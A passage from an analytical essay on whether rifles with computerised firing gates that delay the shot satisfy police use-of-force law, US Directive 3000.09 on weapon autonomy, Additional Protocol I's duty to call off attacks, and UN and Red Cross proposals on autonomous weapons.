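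An English court could reach a similar result by treating the held trigger as one continuing act. In Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner (1968), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The judges held that leaving the car there continued the original act, so his later intention made it an assault. By the same reasoning, an officer who keeps squeezing after realising that the gunman has surrendered could not rely on the honest belief he held when he first pressed the trigger. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a rifle with a firing gate.

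If the surrender came only 0.2 s before the discharge, almost nobody could have released the trigger in time. The officer would probably escape blame in both countries, but the shot was still unnecessary when fired, and the police force had chosen the weapon. In McCann v United Kingdom (1995), which concerned British soldiers who killed three IRA members in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights judged the soldiers' actions separately from the planning of the operation. It accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot, but found that the authorities had violated the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation. A court in a similar case could examine why a police force had issued a rifle with a delay, what it had taught officers about that delay, and whether an ordinary trigger would have done as well.

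### What the software would have to recognise

To respond to a change in the threat, the software would have to detect at least whether the gunman was still holding a weapon, where it pointed, whether his hands were opening or rising, and whether someone else had entered the line of fire. A good camera might show all of this, but the software would also have to assess whether he was still dangerous, since a man can put down one gun while reaching for another. Human Rights Watch says companies already market video software for spotting weapons, but warns that it may miss clues such as facial expressions and tone of voice.

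A modest version could block shots but never start one. Brief mistakes would then add little delay, because the gate checks again a tenth of a second later. If the software wrongly blocked one good shot in twenty, the mean wait in the hostage example would grow only from 0.85 to about 0.90 s. A lasting mistake would be much worse. If the software fails to recognise the gun in a man's hand, it will probably fail at the next check too, and it could keep blocking the officer's shot while the man prepares to shoot the hostage.

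Police would want a way to bypass the software, but an officer who bypassed it would lose its protection against shooting someone who is surrendering. An officer who trusted the software to detect a surrender might also watch the gunman less closely. A system that detected only some surrenders could still prevent some wrongful shots if officers treated it as a backup and kept watching for themselves. A trial could test this with actors who surrender at different moments while officers hold the triggers of non-firing weapons.

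### Human Rights Watch and the limits of "autonomous"

Human Rights Watch, working with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would breach human rights law if police used them. A killing by police must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The organisation doubts that a machine could judge any of these, because it would have to interpret people's intentions and could not talk someone into giving up. People might also behave differently in front of a machine. A suspect who did not know how to surrender to a robot might look frightened, and the robot might mistake his fear for a threat.

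Some of these objections would weaken if software became better at interpreting behaviour. Police officers also misread people, and they can fire out of fear. Human Rights Watch concedes that people commit serious violations, but says they can also respect others' rights and face the consequences when they don't. It also argues from dignity that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it decide to kill would be wrong even if it always picked the right person.

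The organisation defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets from sensor data, without a person approving or reviewing the attack. A rifle with a held trigger falls outside this definition if an officer chose the target. So does the Hebron station, if Mor described it correctly. Human Rights Watch considers military software that suggests targets dangerous, but likewise does not call it an autonomous weapon, because a person still intervenes before the attack. By the same reasoning, a station that picks its own target and waits for an officer to confirm would also fall outside the definition, although an officer with half a second to look may contribute very little to the decision.

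The treaty that Human Rights Watch wants would include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, covering how people use force and not just particular kinds of weapon. Its report also warns that the presence of autonomous weapons could frighten people away from protests. Amro's fear at the checkpoint suggests that a gun under a soldier's control can have much the same effect.

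The most demanding standard in the report comes from two UN experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, who wrote in 2016 that police at an assembly must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". An officer holding the trigger can prevent the shot until the last fraction of a second, but does not choose when it is fired. A strict reading would exclude the weapon from crowd control. A looser reading would allow it if the officer could reliably stop the shot, which is less likely with a steady remote mount.

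The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons applies only to that department, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic observed in 2023 that no government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in law enforcement. A police department that bought a rifle whose computer delays the shot after the trigger is pulled would have to rely on state law and its own rules. Federal courts would normally consider the delay only after an officer had shot someone.

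## Legal and policy texts for armed forces

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to handle the "timing of when to fire", as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Under the same condition, the weapon may also find, track and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator.

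Under that definition, a person does not have to decide the moment of firing. But the directive's broader general rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and using force involves more than picking a target. The law of war also obliges soldiers to call off an attack if certain facts change, which can happen while a soldier is holding the trigger.

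### What the directive requires of a gated rifle

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach the troops. A rifle that requires the shooter to hold the trigger needs neither approval, unless it also has a mode for selecting targets itself. Officials should document why the exemption applies.

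Some features in the makers' patents come close to making a rifle autonomous. Ehrlich's patent covers a sight that locks onto the nearest potential target after a shot, and the Arbel can keep firing while the operator holds the trigger. Each feature alone seems to leave the rifle semi-autonomous. With Ehrlich's sight, the shooter must still pull the trigger and so can decline the new target, and the Arbel's operator has chosen what to shoot at. But a weapon with both features could fire at one person and then the next on a single trigger pull, although the operator had selected only the first.

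The operator might reply that he had selected the whole group. The directive allows this for a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not for a general class of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the definition leaves unclear how tightly bounded a group must be. In its example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. A soldier who designates four men walking together could face the same problem within seconds if the men run into a crowd.

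The exemptions are wider for weapons that target drones than for those that target people. Even an autonomous gun can avoid the senior review if an operator supervises it, it defends a base or a crewed vehicle against urgent or massed attacks, and it selects equipment rather than people as targets. A remote station that chose which drones to shoot could therefore qualify.

Every semi-autonomous weapon still needs a legal review before the department buys or modifies it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened this review for counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the corrected November memo, completed reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Task Force 401, according to Vincent. Ten days may be enough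 to review a sight that soldiers will use only against drones. But soldiers can also aim some of these sights at people, and lawyers who consider only drones have no reason to examine whether a soldier can release the trigger in time when a person surrenders.

The directive also requires controls to make clear to a trained operator which actions he has to perform and which the system will perform, show him the system's status, and give him clear procedures for switching functions on and off. TrackingPoint's M300 manual was written for civilian buyers and is not subject to the directive, but it would fall short on at least one point because it does not specify what happens if the tracker loses the target while the shooter is holding the trigger.

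The directive also requires the weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. This duty comes closest to regulating the wait before firing. The directive sets no number of seconds, but for a held trigger it suggests a time limit, after which the rifle would cancel the lock and the shooter would have to designate the target again. The early TrackingPoint rifle did something similar when it dropped a tag because the shooter had taken too long.

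In the rifle model, the unsteady shooter waits an average of 3.3 seconds for the rifle to fire. If the rifle cancelled each pull after two seconds, about 54% of his pulls would end without a shot, but no shot would come more than two seconds after he consented to it. The limit would help most if he stopped watching the target after squeezing. Suppose again that something that should prevent the shot happens once every 100 seconds on average. An inattentive shooter would fire wrongly about 3% of the time without a limit and about 1% with one, provided that he looked properly before each new squeeze. An attentive shooter who needs half a second to let go would gain nothing, because the weapon would still fire before he let go 14% of the time if the change came early in the hold.

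The directive is less precise about a target whose status changes between the trigger pull and the shot. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include using force against people the operator did not intend to target. If a soldier surrenders while the shooter is holding the trigger, and the shooter notices, the soldier is the intended target when the shooter pulls the trigger but not when the weapon fires. The definition does not specify which moment counts.

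### Bullets and the exclusion of unguided munitions

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unguided munitions, which include ordinary rifle bullets. Read broadly, this would exempt every gun that fires ordinary bullets, no matter how much its computer does.

That reading is hard to accept. It would exempt a gun turret that chose and shot people without an operator, simply because nothing steers its bullets after they leave the barrel. It would also leave little purpose for the words "timing of when to fire", which suit a gun better than a guided missile. On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers only the bullet, and the directive can still apply to the weapon system formed by the rifle, sight and trigger. The Army's acceptance that the directive covered ATLAS, a project for vehicle guns, supports this reading.

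The question hardly matters for a rifle with an ordinary trigger and a computed aiming point, such as the one the M157 displays, because the soldier chooses both the target and when to fire. For SMASH, the answer determines whether the duties on controls and on ending engagements apply. The Pentagon could settle this by adding a sentence to the next version of the directive.

### The revision that was due in September

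In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for the update and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline therefore passed by the end of September at the latest. The Washington Post found that no new version had appeared by then, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI.

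No replacement for the directive appears to have become public by early December either. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a related memo of 30 November that sets dates for a new command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Her article does not mention the directive. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 wording remains the best public guide to American policy.

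The White House order requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but it does not mention firing gates. A new directive could apply that requirement to a held trigger by requiring tests of how often operators manage to stop a shot. A looser directive could require only that releasing the trigger stops the shot in principle, even if a steady shooter almost never has time to release it.

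Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not define an "appropriate level" of human judgment or specify who determines it. It also noted that the 2023 version had replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with the weaker "will". In 2016, American diplomats had defended the lack of a definition, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. That argument has some merit, since a sailor facing a missile and a soldier watching a street need different rules. But without a definition, a designer cannot tell whether half a second to reconsider is enough.

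Congress may put the phrase about human judgment into law without defining it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like.

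American allies use similarly general language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies whether a person must choose when the weapon fires.

### The duty to call off an attack

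Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in some circumstances. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must do so if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

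Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*). They include anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend himself, provided that he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises the person's condition or should recognise it in the circumstances.

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not join. Customary law still forbids both countries from shooting people who surrender. The regulations attached to the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, already prohibited killing an enemy who had laid down his arms and surrendered.

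Article 57(2)(b) does not name the person who must cancel the attack. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary applies the duty to those who planned the attack, but primarily to those carrying it out. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. A soldier holding a trigger meets the British test until letting go would be too late to stop the shot. After that, he can no longer stop it, just as a rifleman cannot stop a bullet he has already fired.

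A soldier concentrating on his aiming mark might miss a change that would be obvious to anyone looking. The Protocol only partly excuses him. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Article 41 protects a person whose surrender he should have recognised. A soldier who squeezes the trigger early therefore has a duty to keep watching. Whether he has committed a war crime is a separate question. The Protocol's grave breaches include attacking a person *in the knowledge* that he is out of the fight, and an honest failure to notice raised hands within half a second would not normally meet that test.

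Lawyers could also disagree about whether the attack begins when the soldier squeezes the trigger or when the rifle fires. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and squeezing the trigger while a gate blocks the shot harms nobody. Under either reading, the soldier must release the trigger if he learns that his target has surrendered during the wait, because the target would already be protected when the rifle fires, or because an attack already under way must be suspended.

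Fewer changes in the situation require a soldier to call off a shot than require a police officer to do so, because an officer generally needs an imminent threat before he may shoot. An enemy soldier who drops his rifle and runs for cover has not clearly surrendered, so he usually remains a lawful target. A squad that throws down its weapons and raises its hands has surrendered and may not be shot, even if the shooter locked onto one of its members two seconds earlier.

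The people who choose the weapon have duties too. Article 57 requires planners to take feasible precautions when they choose the means and methods of an attack, and Article 36 requires states to examine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. If a commander sends soldiers into a building where enemies may surrender at close range, he has good reason to order them to use the plain aiming dot. For soldiers shooting at drones above a town, the gate may be the better precaution.

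### Is the moment of firing part of the decision?

One can accept all of these duties and still regard timing as part of carrying out an attack rather than deciding on it. A commander who orders a gun crew to fire has decided to attack, even though he does not choose the exact instant. With every weapon, some time also passes between the last human act and the weapon's effect. A bomb dropped from high altitude may fall for half a minute, and the crew's legal responsibility depends on what they could know and do before they released it. On this view, a computer that looks for a better instant within the next second or two changes the accuracy of the attack but not whom the soldier has decided to attack. Directive 3000.09 largely follows this approach.

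The opposing argument is that an attack on the same person can be lawful at one moment and unlawful the next, so choosing the target does not settle whether the shot will be lawful. A soldier who squeezes the trigger early consents to a shot in circumstances he has not yet seen. When he times the shot himself, he has to judge that the present moment is a good one, which gives him a last chance to notice a reason not to fire. The computer's check of the aim does not replace that judgment. Supporters of this argument can accept that nobody can recall a bullet in flight, because the flight time is unavoidable, but designers choose to add a delay between the trigger and the shot.

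A defender of the gate could argue that both sides misdescribe it, because it blocks shots and never starts one. Without it, the same squeeze of the trigger would fire the weapon at once, with worse aim and no chance to release the trigger first. The soldier has already authorised every shot the gate permits, so the computer restrains him without taking any decision away from him.

Suppose two riflemen each need two seconds to bring their aim onto an enemy, who clearly raises his hands in surrender after one second. The first has an ordinary rifle and is waiting until his aim is good to pull the trigger, so he doesn't pull it. The second has been squeezing the trigger from the start, but his gate won't open for another second, so he has enough time to let go.

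If the enemy makes an ambiguous movement and both riflemen hesitate, the ordinary rifle does not fire. The gated rifle, whose trigger is already squeezed, fires unless its user releases the trigger. The claim that a gate only withholds fire is therefore true of what happens after the squeeze. But a gated rifle may still fire when the same soldier would not have fired an ordinary one, because the gate encourages him to squeeze sooner.

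The surrender also shows a weakness in the comparison with the gun crew. When a commander leaves the timing to a crew, its members can see that something is wrong and refuse to fire, whereas a soldier who leaves it to a computer is usually the only person left who can stop the shot. The duty to reconsider also still applies if the timing is called "execution", because that duty falls primarily on the people who execute the attack.

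The case for treating timing as execution is much stronger when the target is a drone than when it is a person. A drone cannot surrender, and if a gate reduces stray rounds, as the earlier model suggests, it is a worthwhile restraint that protects people living under the line of fire. The soldier may still need to reconsider, for example on realising that the drone belongs to a television crew and is a civilian object, or when it flies low over a crowd. But these facts change more slowly than a person can raise his hands to surrender.

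A soldier may choose the right target and still hit a bystander who crosses the line of fire. If a sight shows a strip 10 m wide at a range of 100 m, someone who enters at the edge reaches the centre in about 3.3 s when walking at 1.5 m/s, or in 1 s when running at 5 m/s. An attentive soldier should have time to release the trigger in both cases. If the bystander walks out of a doorway half a metre from the line of fire, the soldier has about a third of a second, which is too short with an ordinary trigger as well.

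The law permits some attacks that endanger civilians, because Article 57 requires weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. But if a bystander is standing directly in front of the target, the bullet may hit the bystander and achieve nothing, so the shot would be very hard to justify. A gate that checks only alignment would still allow this shot, so it would be a much fuller restraint if it also detected people in the way. Ehrlich's patent at least describes changing the firing zone when others are moving nearby.

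For attacks on people, the argument that timing is part of the decision fits the Protocol best, but this does not mean a soldier must personally choose the moment of firing. The Protocol requires him to call off the attack when he should and can. A held trigger allows this if the wait is long enough for him to act and he keeps watching the person throughout, however long the wait lasts.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

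Governments have been debating autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on the duration and area of use, and supervision that allows a person to intervene in time.

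If gated rifles counted as autonomous weapons, the Red Cross's proposal would ban their use against people. In the Red Cross's 2021 description, an autonomous weapon, once activated, applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not choose or even know the specific target and the precise time or place of the attack. A soldier with SMASH may not know the precise time, but he has chosen the specific target, and his rifle fires because its aim is good rather than because an object matches a profile. The Red Cross's definition therefore almost certainly excludes his rifle.

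A gated rifle also falls outside the UN description. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), lethal autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. The government experts' 2025 drafts covered weapons that could identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. A gated rifle needs a person to designate the target and keep the trigger pressed until the shot. A station that waited for an operator to confirm each target would probably fall outside too, as under Human Rights Watch's definition.

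In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but only after the United States and Russia weakened the draft. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relies on the Washington Post, reports that the two countries removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation. They also deleted a provision that would have required a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. That provision might have helped with weapons that suggest targets, but as reported it set no limit on the time between the check and the strike, so the facts could have changed after a person approved the target.

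The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, the Guardian reported that Russia had obstructed stricter limits, that the United States did not support binding rules, and that more than 100 states wanted a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution the previous month in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

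The experts could still broaden the definition to include weapons that control only the moment of firing. That would cover SMASH and the Arbel, but also many tank guns and the release computers on strike aircraft, which armed forces have used for decades. States that own such weapons are unlikely to agree.
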